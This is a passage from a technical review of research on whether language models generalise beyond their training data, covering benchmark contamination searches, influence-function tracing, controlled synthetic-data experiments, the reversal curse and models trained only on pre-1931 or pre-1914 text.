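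Spiesberger and colleagues searched the training data of Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the data behind its models. They embedded a random 1% of the pretraining data and all of the post-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text by their count. They then looked in particular for duplicates of two programming benchmarks, MBPP (short Python exercises for beginners) and CodeForces (problems from programming competitions).

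For each problem, they took either the closest 100 or a random 100 texts from the 0.1% of each of five training data sets with the highest cosine similarity to the problem. Google's Gemini 3 Flash compared each of these texts with the test problem. Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model, then rechecked the pairs that Flash had accepted to determine whether the training text supplies the algorithm that the test problem needs.

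Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate among its closest 100 matches, as did 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. The researchers found no duplicates of MuSR's murder mysteries, which are long stories with a culprit to identify. They found that the reinforcement learning data contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test set for ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic grid puzzles. The Olmo team has since fixed this error.

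Standard filters remove few of the semantic duplicates. The 13-word matching from the GPT-3 paper catches 6.09% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.10% of the MBPP pairs. Together, all the filters that Spiesberger and colleagues tried catch 10.87% and 0.57%. These shares may be low partly because the Olmo team had already filtered the data, which may have removed the copies that are easiest to catch. Even so, the string matching that most developers report cannot establish that a corpus is free of test material.

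Spiesberger and colleagues checked the first judge against 190 pairs that they had labelled by hand. It accepted at least 96% of the pairs that pose the same task. Among pairs in which the test problem is a special case of the training problem, it missed 30.4% from CodeForces and 16.5% from MBPP. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs that are not duplicates. They conclude that their estimates are lower bounds, and another reason to think so is that they did not search 99% of the pretraining text.

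The headline figures count problems with at least one duplicate, so a few false matches can inflate them. If the judges wrongly accepted only 1% of pairs, with errors independent across pairs, 63% of problems with 100 candidates each would have at least one false duplicate. A check of 190 pairs is too small to rule out a 1% error rate, although the second judge should remove some of the false matches. The MBPP result is more reliable because the closest match is a duplicate for about 90% of problems, compared with only 28.4% for CodeForces.

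The definition of a duplicate matters more than the judge's errors. The researchers had a language model sort 2,350 confirmed pairs by type, and it classified 63.2% of the CodeForces pairs and 42.9% of the MBPP pairs as different problems with the same algorithm. Only about a quarter of the CodeForces pairs and a fifth of the MBPP pairs were close restatements or paraphrases in the same language.

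One MBPP problem, for example, is to find the largest surplus of 0s over 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its duplicate is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. The same method solves both if each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1. Noticing this is arguably the hardest part of the problem, and a model that solves the first task after learning the second has generalised in a fairly demanding way. So the search is good evidence that the corpus contains the methods behind most of these problems, but weaker evidence that it contains the problems themselves.

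### Training on duplicates

To find out how duplicates affect test scores, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or semantic duplicates of one half of a benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model from Anthropic, wrote the worked answers for the training items. The researchers then tested Olmo 3 on the original items of both halves and, as a control, on a related benchmark. They use "shallow generalisation" to mean a gain that appears on the unseen half but not on the control.

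The researchers made the semantic duplicates by changing the test items. For MuSR, they kept the logic that identifies the murderer but wrote a new story and changed the facts about the innocent suspect. For ZebraLogic, they paraphrased the puzzles, and for MBPP, they used reworded tasks and alternative Python solutions.

| Benchmark and control | Training items | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
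|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, TrueDetective | None | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| | Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| | Semantic duplicates | 87.5% | 87.9% | 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic, ARC-Challenge | None | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| | Exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| | Semantic duplicates | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| MBPP, HumanEval | None | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| | Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
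| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

On MuSR, the model gained just as much on the mysteries it had not seen as on those it had, and remembering answers can't explain the gain on the unseen ones. But one procedure generated all the mysteries, so the two halves are like an i.i.d. split, and practice on one ought to help with the other. The quality of the worked answers also mattered. In a shorter run on exact copies, the score reached 87.1% with answers from Claude Opus 4.5 and 82.5% with answers from the weaker GPT-4.1 mini. Some of the gain may therefore come from good examples of reasoning about murder mysteries, whether or not they duplicate a test item. Training on fresh mysteries, with answers from the same teacher, would separate this effect from that of duplication.

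Spiesberger and colleagues compared duplicates with other training texts on similar topics by fine-tuning Olmo 3 on the non-duplicate corpus items closest to the benchmark in cosine similarity. The MuSR score hardly changed, at 65.3% or 68.6% depending on the data set, and the ZebraLogic score fell to 22.9%. The comparison is weak for MuSR because nothing in the searched data resembled a murder mystery, and even the closest match had a similarity of only about 0.4.

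The ZebraLogic results don't fit the pattern well. Semantic duplicates barely helped, and a version that combined paraphrase, reordered clues and substituted categories lowered scores on both halves by more than eight points. The model had also been trained on many of the "unseen" puzzles during reinforcement learning.

The controls also give little support to the word "shallow". Olmo 3 scores 28.3% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so the benchmark may be too hard to show any improvement. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. HumanEval, another set of Python problems, is the only control that closely resembles its benchmark, and semantic duplicates raised the HumanEval score by nearly 12 points. The researchers acknowledge that their controls are imperfect and recommend choosing ones on which a model scores well above chance.

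In another experiment, they used a more realistic number of duplicates. About 40% of the texts they sampled from the closest 0.1% were duplicates of the MBPP problem, so each problem had about 4 duplicates in every 10,000 training examples (0.4 × 0.001). To match this rate for MuSR, they made four semantic duplicates of each of 125 mysteries and put all 500 into a training set of 10,000. They also trained the same models on a set without duplicates and on a set with four exact copies of each mystery. The table shows accuracy on the 125 unseen mysteries after ten passes over the data.

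| Model | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Semantic duplicates raised scores on unseen items by 10 to 11 points in all three models. The result for Olmo is the least certain, because the duplicates had made no difference after five passes, and some of the later gap appeared because the model trained without them got worse. That model ended close to 50%, the score expected from guessing between two suspects.

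The rate is natural for MBPP but not for MuSR, which had no duplicates in the searched data. Beginners' Python exercises are probably among the most common kinds of problem in any corpus. The experiment estimates what would happen if murder mysteries were equally common and made up 5% of the training set. Under those conditions, a modest amount of similar material makes a kind of problem much easier, as we would expect if the near-i.i.d. claim were true. The experiment doesn't measure how many kinds of problem have that much similar material in the corpus.

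### Practice on the format of a test

A model can gain an advantage on a benchmark even if its training data contain no duplicates of any test item. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) study "training on the test task", by which they mean any use of knowledge about a test when choosing training data. For example, a developer might add question-and-answer examples to pretraining, or pick the mixture of texts that gives the best benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard this as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but argue that it distorts comparisons between models.

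They tested 56 base models (models without post-training) with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. To compare models of different sizes, they fitted this equation to the scores:

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is accuracy, C is pretraining computation, and r is the score from random guessing. Accuracy stays at the guessing level when log C is below c, and rises at the rate α above that point. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models over older ones trained with the same computation. θ was about 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

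They then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material before testing it again. For MMLU, this was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. The newer models' advantage fell to about half a point on both benchmarks, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The older models improved much more, presumably because their earlier training had included less material of this kind.

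Another experiment separates the effect of training on the multiple-choice format from the effect of leaked questions. ARC and HellaSwag also offer four answers to each question, but the usual scoring method does not show them to the model. It selects the answer that the model rates as the most probable continuation of the question. With this method, newer models had practically no advantage. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions with lettered options, newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. If the newer models had memorised the questions, they should have led in both versions. The lead disappeared after all models had been trained on multiple-choice questions.

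The reverse change had the same effect. Without lettered options, the newer models' lead on MMLU shrank from 7 points to less than one. The newer models were mainly better at answering multiple-choice questions and did not necessarily know more.

These models date from 2024 or earlier. Developers now routinely post-train on questions and answers, so lack of practice with multiple-choice questions is unlikely to hold back a leading model of 2026. The same problem can still arise with newer kinds of test. The MuSR results may be an example, since learning how such mysteries work would raise scores on both halves of the benchmark.

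For the near-i.i.d. claim, this means a developer can make the training data more like a benchmark without making them more like what people ask. A user who never asks multiple-choice questions gains little from a model's training on them. Giving every model the same amount of such training makes comparisons fairer, but it also moves them all closer to the test, so the adjusted scores are even weaker evidence of performance on unfamiliar tasks.

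### How much of the output is new

Searches can also start from a model's output. If the model mostly copied passages from its training corpus, long n-grams in its output should also occur in that corpus. In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) measured the share of n-grams in model output that do not occur in the training corpus. They compared output from the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters, with the full text of the Pile, the 334-billion-token corpus used to train them.

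The share of new n-grams always rises with n, so a model's share has to be compared with a baseline. Merrill and colleagues used Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile was collected. In ordinary sampling, 93% of the 10-grams from the largest Pythia model were new, compared with 98% in the human texts. For 2-grams, the model's share was higher, at 8% compared with 5% in the human texts. Many of the longer copied sequences came from software licences and other standard text that occurs thousands of times in the corpus.

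The model therefore copies somewhat more than people do, but most of its longer phrases are new. The result depends heavily on temperature, a setting that controls how often the program picks something other than the most probable next token. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable one, and only 69% of the 10-token runs were new. Larger models also copied more than smaller ones.

This is evidence against the idea that models only repeat their training text, but it is at most weak evidence against the near-i.i.d. claim. The human texts come from sources that the Pile also contains, and Merrill and colleagues consider them in-distribution. If 98% of the 10-token runs in ordinary in-distribution text are new, then new wording doesn't show that a model has generalised beyond its training distribution. A new run of words can also restate an old idea, or be nonsense.

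Their search also showed how much repeated text can distort held-out loss. Of the 1,000-token passages they took from the Pile's held-out documents, 2.4% occurred in full in the training set, and 25% shared a run of at least 50 tokens with it. The version of the Pile they used had not been deduplicated.

Tools for searching open corpora have since become much faster. *OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a system that searches an OLMo model's full training data, several trillion tokens including post-training data, for word-for-word matches with the model's response. It shows the matching passages and their source documents while the user waits.

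A match does not prove that the model took the words from that document. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports an experiment on 1,000 passages that OLMo-2-1B had memorised, meaning that it could continue the first 25 tokens with exactly the next 25. The researchers removed every word-for-word occurrence of these passages from the training data and trained the model again. The new model still completed a significant fraction of them exactly. It may have learned from near-copies, or the continuations may have been easy to predict from similar text.

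### Tracing answers to documents

The direct way to find out whether a model relied on a document is to remove the document, train again and see what changes. Nobody can afford this for millions of documents and a large model. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining:

influence of x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ is the model's parameters, L(x, θ) is the loss on document x, and f is the log-probability that the model assigns to a particular answer. The gradient ∇L describes how the loss on the document changes as the parameters change. Multiplying it by −H⁻¹, where H describes the curvature of the total training loss, gives the approximate shift in the parameters if the document counted slightly more in training. Multiplying by ∇f converts this shift into a change in the log-probability of the answer. A positive influence means the document made the answer more likely.

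*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. The researchers ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions per model. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope between two points, and linear equations. For each question, they looked for the answer in the 500 most influential documents.

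| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

For reasoning questions, the influential documents tended to show how to solve problems of the same kind. Documents with a formula or program for calculating a slope were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question usually had a similar influence on the others, even though the numbers differed. Questions that looked similar but required no calculation mostly did not show this correlation. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models draw on documents that demonstrate a procedure rather than look up stored answers.

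The main weakness, which the researchers acknowledge, is the sample of documents. It contains 2.5 billion tokens, only part of what the models trained on, and documents outside it may contain the answers and have more influence. They point out that the sample did contain answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, in documents that didn't reach the top 500. But they found only three such steps for the slope and equation questions, so the absence of answers from the top 500 is less informative there. They also left out the fine-tuning data, and they chose types of question on which the models were at least 80% correct, so the results may not carry over to harder reasoning.

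Influence scores are estimates, and other methods can rank documents differently. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison, DATE-LM, in which no single attribution method was best across tasks. The paper's own experiments suggest that timing also matters, because science and mathematics texts became more important relative to other texts later in training. Ruis and colleagues did test their method by retraining a fine-tuned model. Removing the documents that the method ranked as influential reduced accuracy significantly more than removing the same number at random.

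This work and the search of Olmo 3's data both describe a model that encounters a method in training and applies it to a new case, although one paper finds generalisation and the other contamination. For example, a program that calculates the slope between any two points would probably count as a semantic duplicate of a question about two particular points, because anyone who has learned the general task can solve the special case. Whether the corpus covers the new case depends on the definition of coverage, as it did with the recombination reading, and further searches won't settle the question.

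### From benchmark questions to real requests

Even a perfect search for benchmark questions would not measure how much of real use a corpus covers. People discuss benchmarks online, copy them and write similar exercises, so benchmark questions are easier to find in a corpus than most real requests. Real requests often include private material that no public corpus can contain, such as a company's own code or a letter that arrived this morning. The four benchmarks in the Olmo study also ranged from no duplicates to duplicates of every problem, so they give no typical figure to apply to real use.

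Researchers could run the same search on a log of real requests, but they would need a new definition of a duplicate. Two programming problems count as duplicates if one algorithm solves both. A request to make an email to a colleague sound friendlier has many good answers, and no algorithm produces them, so it isn't clear which training texts would be enough for a model to learn the task.

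## Experiments that control what a model is trained on

Searching a corpus can rarely show that something is missing from it. Some researchers avoid this problem by building the training data themselves. They generate it with a program, delete part of a real corpus, or accept only text from before a certain date, and then train a model on the result. They know what they left out, so "out-of-distribution" has a definite meaning. If they also train a model on the full data, they can attribute the difference between the two models to the missing part, apart from chance variation between training runs.

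Few organisations can afford to train a large model even once, so most of these experiments use small models and very simple data.

### Spelling mistakes in a corpus without any

TinyStories is a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4, which hardly ever misspells a word. Suresh and colleagues, who also ran the typo tests on MMLU, trained a model with 25 million parameters on 650 million tokens of these stories, so it had seen essentially no typos. They made every character its own token because most tokenisers split a misspelt word into different pieces from the correct one, which would have added a second change on top of the typo.

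They then misspelt a growing share of the words in unseen stories, with one typo per word, and measured the model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder. This second network describes the activity at each token as a sum of a few "features" from a fixed list, which had 4,096 entries in this case. Describing unusual activity tends to take more features. With a typo in every word, the sixth of the model's eight layers activated nearly 30% more distinct features than on clean text, and the number rose almost linearly with the share of misspelt words. So a model's response to inputs outside its training data can change gradually even when the data have a sharp boundary.

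More active features do not necessarily mean worse output. Suresh and colleagues report falls in accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's models, which were certainly trained on text containing typos. In Llama, the number of active features rose as accuracy fell, which suggests a connection but does not prove that one causes the other.

The method does offer a possible way to fill in the missing measure of "close to". The researchers ranked misspelt stories by a score that combines the number and rarity of active features with the error that remains after adding those features up. Fine-tuning the small model on stories from the top 30% gave a final loss more than 3% lower than fine-tuning on the bottom 10%. The ranking therefore gives some indication of which texts the model can learn most from. However, it does not provide a density ratio, and computing it requires access to a model's internals.

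### Familiar parts in new combinations

The recombination reading requires only that a model succeed whenever it knows all the parts of an input, which experiments with generated data can test.

Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained transformers with 9.5 million parameters on sequences of numbers instead of text. Each sequence lists inputs and outputs of a hidden function f,

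x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂), …, xₙ

and the model has to predict f(xₙ). Some functions were linear with 20 non-zero coefficients ("dense"), and others were linear with only two ("sparse"). A model trained on an equal mixture did about as well on each family as a model trained on that family alone, so it could tell from the examples which family it was dealing with. Models trained on only one of the families did poorly on the other, although both are linear.

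The researchers then trained a model on straight lines and waves and tested it on weighted sums of the two:

f(x) = w × line(x) + (1 − w) × wave(x)

The model predicted both lines and waves well. Its predictions for their weighted sum stayed reasonable when the weight w was close to 0 or 1, but became erratic when both parts contributed substantially, even though adding two familiar functions is one of the simplest forms of recombination.

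The waves also test the occurrence reading. Their average frequency in training was 1, and the chance of a frequency below 0.01 or above 5 was less than one in ten million. A training run of about a billion sequences would therefore include at most about 100 waves with such extreme frequencies. The model handled fairly rare frequencies but failed at the extremes, so these few examples gave it little help.

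*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* tests recombination in chain-of-thought reasoning, where a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The tasks use two operations on short strings of letters. One shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet (APPLE becomes NCCYR), and the other moves the first letter to the end (APPLE becomes PPLEA). Each task applies two operations in a row, possibly the same one twice, so there are four combinations.

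Models trained from scratch solved 100% of tasks with new strings when they had seen the combination of operations in training. After training on three combinations, they solved 0.01% of tasks that used the fourth. Their written reasoning was correct every time, but they then gave the wrong answer, apparently by finishing as they would for a similar combination from training. When models were trained on only one order of the two different operations and tested on the other, their answers were all correct, because the order doesn't affect the final string, but their reasoning was all wrong.

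The models also failed on strings with three or five letters after training on strings with four, and tended to add or drop letters to produce four. However, they quickly learned a previously unseen combination when examples of it made up about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data. A defender of the near-i.i.d. claim could reply that a web corpus would rarely contain less than that share of anything people commonly ask for.

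Three combinations are also very little evidence that a task consists of separate operations. A model can fit such data just as well by treating each pair as a single operation, in which case the fourth pair is a new operation. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, 2026) used more variety and got a very different result. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba with 4 billion parameters, on strings of six symbols and five operations, such as reversing the string or duplicating symbols. Five operations allow 125 chains of three. The table shows accuracy by the number of steps in the test task.

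| Fine-tuning tasks | Steps written out | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | Yes | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| 3 steps | Yes | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| 3 and 5 steps | Yes | 100.0% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% |
| 1 step | No | 10.9% | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 steps | No | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |
| 3 and 5 steps | No | 51.0% | 26.6% | 12.2% | 5.7% |

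The best model was fine-tuned only on tasks with at most five steps, but it solved 90.4% of nine-step tasks. In another test, one operation appeared only in single-step examples. Accuracy on nine-step tasks was between 66.7% and 87.1%, depending on the operation.

Liang and colleagues explain this with a bound. If a model makes an error at step i with probability εᵢ when all earlier steps are correct, then

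probability of any error ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T

for a task with T steps. Their theorem is a version of this for the training loss, with an extra factor that doesn't depend on T. A long task can therefore be new as a whole and still be easy, provided that each step looks like a step from training.

The table suggests that this condition holds only in part. The model trained on single steps solved 91.8% of the three-step tasks. If steps were equally reliable in longer tasks, it would have solved about 0.918³, or 77%, of the nine-step tasks, but it solved 22.3%. Individual steps must have become less reliable, probably because the model had never seen a long list of operations still to be done. The written format also matters. At each step, the model writes down the current string and the remaining operations, which are all it needs for the next step. Without this record, average accuracy on seven-step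 tasks fell from 85.4% to 67.6%.

Qwen3-4B's broad pretraining corpus may well include exercises in reversing strings, so nobody knows how new these tasks were to it. Pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because the same model scored only 5.7% without written steps. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* also reports that after fine-tuning on its tasks, two larger pretrained models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B, failed in much the same way as the paper's small models. The different results more likely come from the variety of the combinations and the format of the steps, though no experiment has changed only these.

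*The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) also reports that transformers trained on synthetic tasks with written steps can generalise out-of-distribution within the same task. The paper does not address generalisation to a different task, which is a larger shift.

### Facts learned in one direction

A corpus can contain a fact without enabling a model to answer every question about it. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They could not control GPT-3's pretraining data, but it could not have contained facts invented for the experiment. Each fact came in 30 different wordings. In one set of 30 facts, every wording put the name before the description, and in another set, every wording put the description first.

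| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

These scores are from the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion parameters. The first row is lower partly because a whole description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. After training with the name first, the model did not give the correct name a higher probability than a random name when asked about the description.

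Berglund and colleagues tried smaller and different models, changed the training settings, increased the data from 3,000 to 40,000 examples, and added other facts in both orders so that the model could learn that facts are reversible. None of this helped. The models could easily reverse a fact when it was in the prompt, so they had the necessary logic and failed only with facts they had learned through training.

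The researchers saw the same pattern with real people. GPT-4 could name a parent for 79% of 1,000 celebrities, but when given the parent's name, it identified the celebrity child in only 33% of cases. This test is less conclusive because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, and the model may have learned to withhold information about private individuals.

Replies to the paper concentrate on how models are trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model that learns partly by filling gaps in a text, scored about 80% on one of the reversal tasks, while Llama scored 0%. A modified fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues train a model on every text twice, once normally and once with the word order reversed but names kept intact.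 They report far better results on reversal tasks than ordinary training with the same amount of computation.

These remedies show that the failure is not inherent in language models, but it is still relevant to the near-i.i.d. claim. Golovneva and colleagues argue that the failure persists even with trillions of training tokens because a few facts are very common and most are rare. Many rare facts will therefore appear in only one order, however large the corpus. The scores above come from models from 2023 or earlier, so they don't show how often a 2026 model makes this mistake.

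The reversal curse also complicates the search for semantic duplicates. A human judge would probably count "A is B" as covering the question "Who is B?", because a person who knows the first can answer the second. But a model that learned the fact only in that direction may be unable to answer the question. So whether a corpus covers a question can depend on how the model learns as well as on what the text means.

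### Grammar without direct examples

Experiments with real text have found more generalisation. *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models Can Generalize from Indirect Evidence* (Patil, Jumelet and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method of removing from a corpus every sentence that contains a certain construction, training a new model on the rest, and testing whether it has learned the construction anyway. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) distinguishes direct evidence, which is the construction itself in the data, from indirect evidence, which is other text from which a learner can infer it.

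*Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), a thesis that includes this work, gives the example of subjects with a prepositional phrase, such as "the keys to the cabinet". The next word would be "are", because the verb agrees with "keys" and not with the nearer noun, "cabinet". A model trained without any such subjects has to infer this rule from simpler sentences and from prepositional phrases elsewhere. Filtering had quite a small effect on the judgements of both kinds of model in the study, so they had mostly learned which sentences were grammatical without direct evidence.

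Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied a much rarer construction in which the singular "a" goes with a plural noun, as in "a beautiful five days". They found that models trained on modest amounts of text can learn it even if the text contains no real instances of it. The models rely on more common related constructions, such as "a few days".

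These models inferred a construction missing from their training data from related ones, which is generalisation by any ordinary definition. A defender of the near-i.i.d. claim can still rightly say that the related constructions were relevant data. But the results mean that a model can succeed on a kind of input that its corpus lacks completely. Yadlowsky's waves showed that a model can also fail on a kind that its corpus contains.

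However, judging sentences is a fairly undemanding test, because a model usually passes if it gives the grammatical sentence even a slightly higher probability than an ungrammatical one. BERT handled subject-verb agreement well but still failed on HANS. Filtering a construction out of real text is also less certain to exclude it than generating text without it, because an automatic filter may miss some sentences.

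Formal languages, whose strings follow exact rules, allow full control over the training data. The rule extrapolation experiment with a's and b's used a formal language. In a talk at Cambridge, Ujvary (2025) described small experiments in which transformers learned such rules and then solved harder tasks than any in their training.

The harder tasks test a common explanation of how language models work. On this view, a model treats its training text as a mixture of sources with different rules and infers from a prompt which rule applies, following Bayes' theorem:

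P(rule | prompt) = P(prompt | rule) × P(rule) / P(prompt)

If a prompt is impossible under every rule in the mixture, P(prompt) is zero, and the formula gives no prediction because it divides by P(prompt). Ujvary reports that the transformers still succeeded in such cases, and attributes this to the tasks being made of smaller parts that the models can reuse. Her explanation fits the results on written steps, but not those on sums of lines and waves, where the parts were just as familiar.

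### What later training needs from pretraining

Even if pretraining leaves something out, a later stage of training might add it. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled the data at every stage. They trained models with 100 million parameters on arithmetic problems from a program that can generate them with any number of operations and in different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was also correct.

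The researchers pretrained a model on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations, then applied reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct solutions. To distinguish new abilities from more reliable use of old ones, they measured how often at least one of 128 attempts at a problem succeeded. A model that can already solve a problem occasionally will usually succeed at least once in 128 attempts, so an improvement on this measure means that the model can solve problems it could not solve before.

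On problems with 2 to 10 operations, the range covered in pretraining, reinforcement learning made the model's first attempt more reliable but did not increase the share of problems it solved at least once in 128 attempts. On longer problems, that share did increase if the practice problems were slightly beyond the pretraining range, with 11 to 14 operations. The gains reached 42% and extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations. They disappeared when the practice problems were so hard that the model almost never solved them even in 128 attempts, because there were then hardly any correct answers to reward.

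The researchers next tested how much pretraining data from a new setting a model needs to transfer what it has learned to that setting. They pretrained models on problems of all lengths in one setting and added a varying share of very simple problems, with only two operations, from another. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on both settings equally. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the models failed to transfer what they had learned to it. At 1%, the models learned to solve even problems with 20 operations in that setting.

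Zhang and colleagues conclude that pretraining has to supply the basic elements, but not complex examples. This supports a modest version of the near-i.i.d. claim, in which the corpus needs to cover only simple material and later training builds on it. But 1% is a very large share of a web corpus. The customs forms in the earlier example made up a ten-thousandth of that. The experiment does not show whether the number of examples or their share matters more. If the number matters more, the requirement is much easier to meet, because 1% of 10 billion tokens is 100 million, which would be only a hundred-thousandth of a corpus of 10 trillion.

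The threshold also depends on the task. On the letter-string task, 0.015% was enough to fix the failures, but the added examples showed exactly the missing combination, whereas here the models had to go from two operations to 20. Real settings also overlap more than generated ones, so a model that has read about zoos already knows something relevant to farms and may need less text about farms to get started.

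Zhang, Neubig and Yue also tested mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning that continues ordinary text prediction on a narrower selection of data. They used problems with 11 to 14 operations for both mid-training and reinforcement learning. With the same amount of computation, combining the two stages did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than reinforcement learning alone. Developers can therefore shift a model's training data towards a particular use after pretraining, so the pretraining corpus alone doesn't determine what is in-distribution for the finished model.

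### Models that stop at a date

Training a model only on old text applies this design to natural language on a larger scale. In principle, the training data contains nothing that people first wrote about after the cut-off date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text published before 1931. According to Willison (2026), the corpus has 260 billion tokens, and the instructions for the chat version come from reference works of the same period. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913.

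Excluding later text is difficult because most of the material is scans of old books, to which libraries and software have added modern text. Luo and colleagues mention an earlier model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, that produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". They report that talkie correctly identified the American president in 1936, although its cut-off is 1930.

The TypewriterLM researchers removed library stamps, catalogue numbers, web addresses and publishers' details from the old texts. They also built the tokeniser from these texts so that it would not contain modern words. Post-training could also leak modern knowledge, since developers often use answers from a modern model. The researchers therefore accepted only answers built from the words of a particular old document, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Claude Opus, a modern model, wrote questions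 to go with the first 1,000 of these answers, and people checked them for later knowledge. Even so, the researchers say removing all leakage remains difficult.

To check the cut-off, Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia and measured how surprising each description was to the model:

surprise = −ln P(description and year) / (ln 2 × length in bytes)

Surprise is the average number of bits per byte that a model would need to encode the text, so a higher value means that the model assigns the text a lower probability. The historical models' surprise was higher for events after their cut-offs, while that of Llama 3.1 8B stayed fairly level throughout. For talkie, surprise rises after 1930, especially for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off, according to a passage from the report quoted in Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only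 on pre-1931 texts*.

A rise in surprise could also come from changes in vocabulary or from the way people write about recent events. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which presents a model of classical Chinese, partly addresses this by using long annals compiled after the model's cut-off. It sorts the entries by the year they describe, so that text about earlier and later years comes from the same kind of work. The paper also notes that a rise should be compared with a control model's results.

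Surprise at later events shows that the filtering largely worked, but it is a poor test of generalisation, because nobody could have inferred from the text of 1913 who would win an election in 1932. A better test would be to explain a later idea in the prompt and ask the model to work with it. Benchmarks come somewhat closer to this, because their questions use modern English and some modern science. Luo and colleagues report the following results for base models, where guessing would score about 25%.

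| Model | Latest text | Parameters | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

Talkie, which was trained on no text from the last 95 years, did better than GPT-2 XL on all three tests. This is some evidence that a model can handle modern questions without modern text, although talkie has more than eight times as many parameters. Qwen3-4B's lead can't be attributed to the dates of its training text alone, because it was also trained on far more text, without scanning errors. The scores also combine questions that a reader in 1913 could have answered with questions about later discoveries. To isolate the effect of the date, someone would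 have to train models of the same size on equal amounts of similarly clean text from different periods, and score the two kinds of question separately.

### Whether small models say anything about large ones

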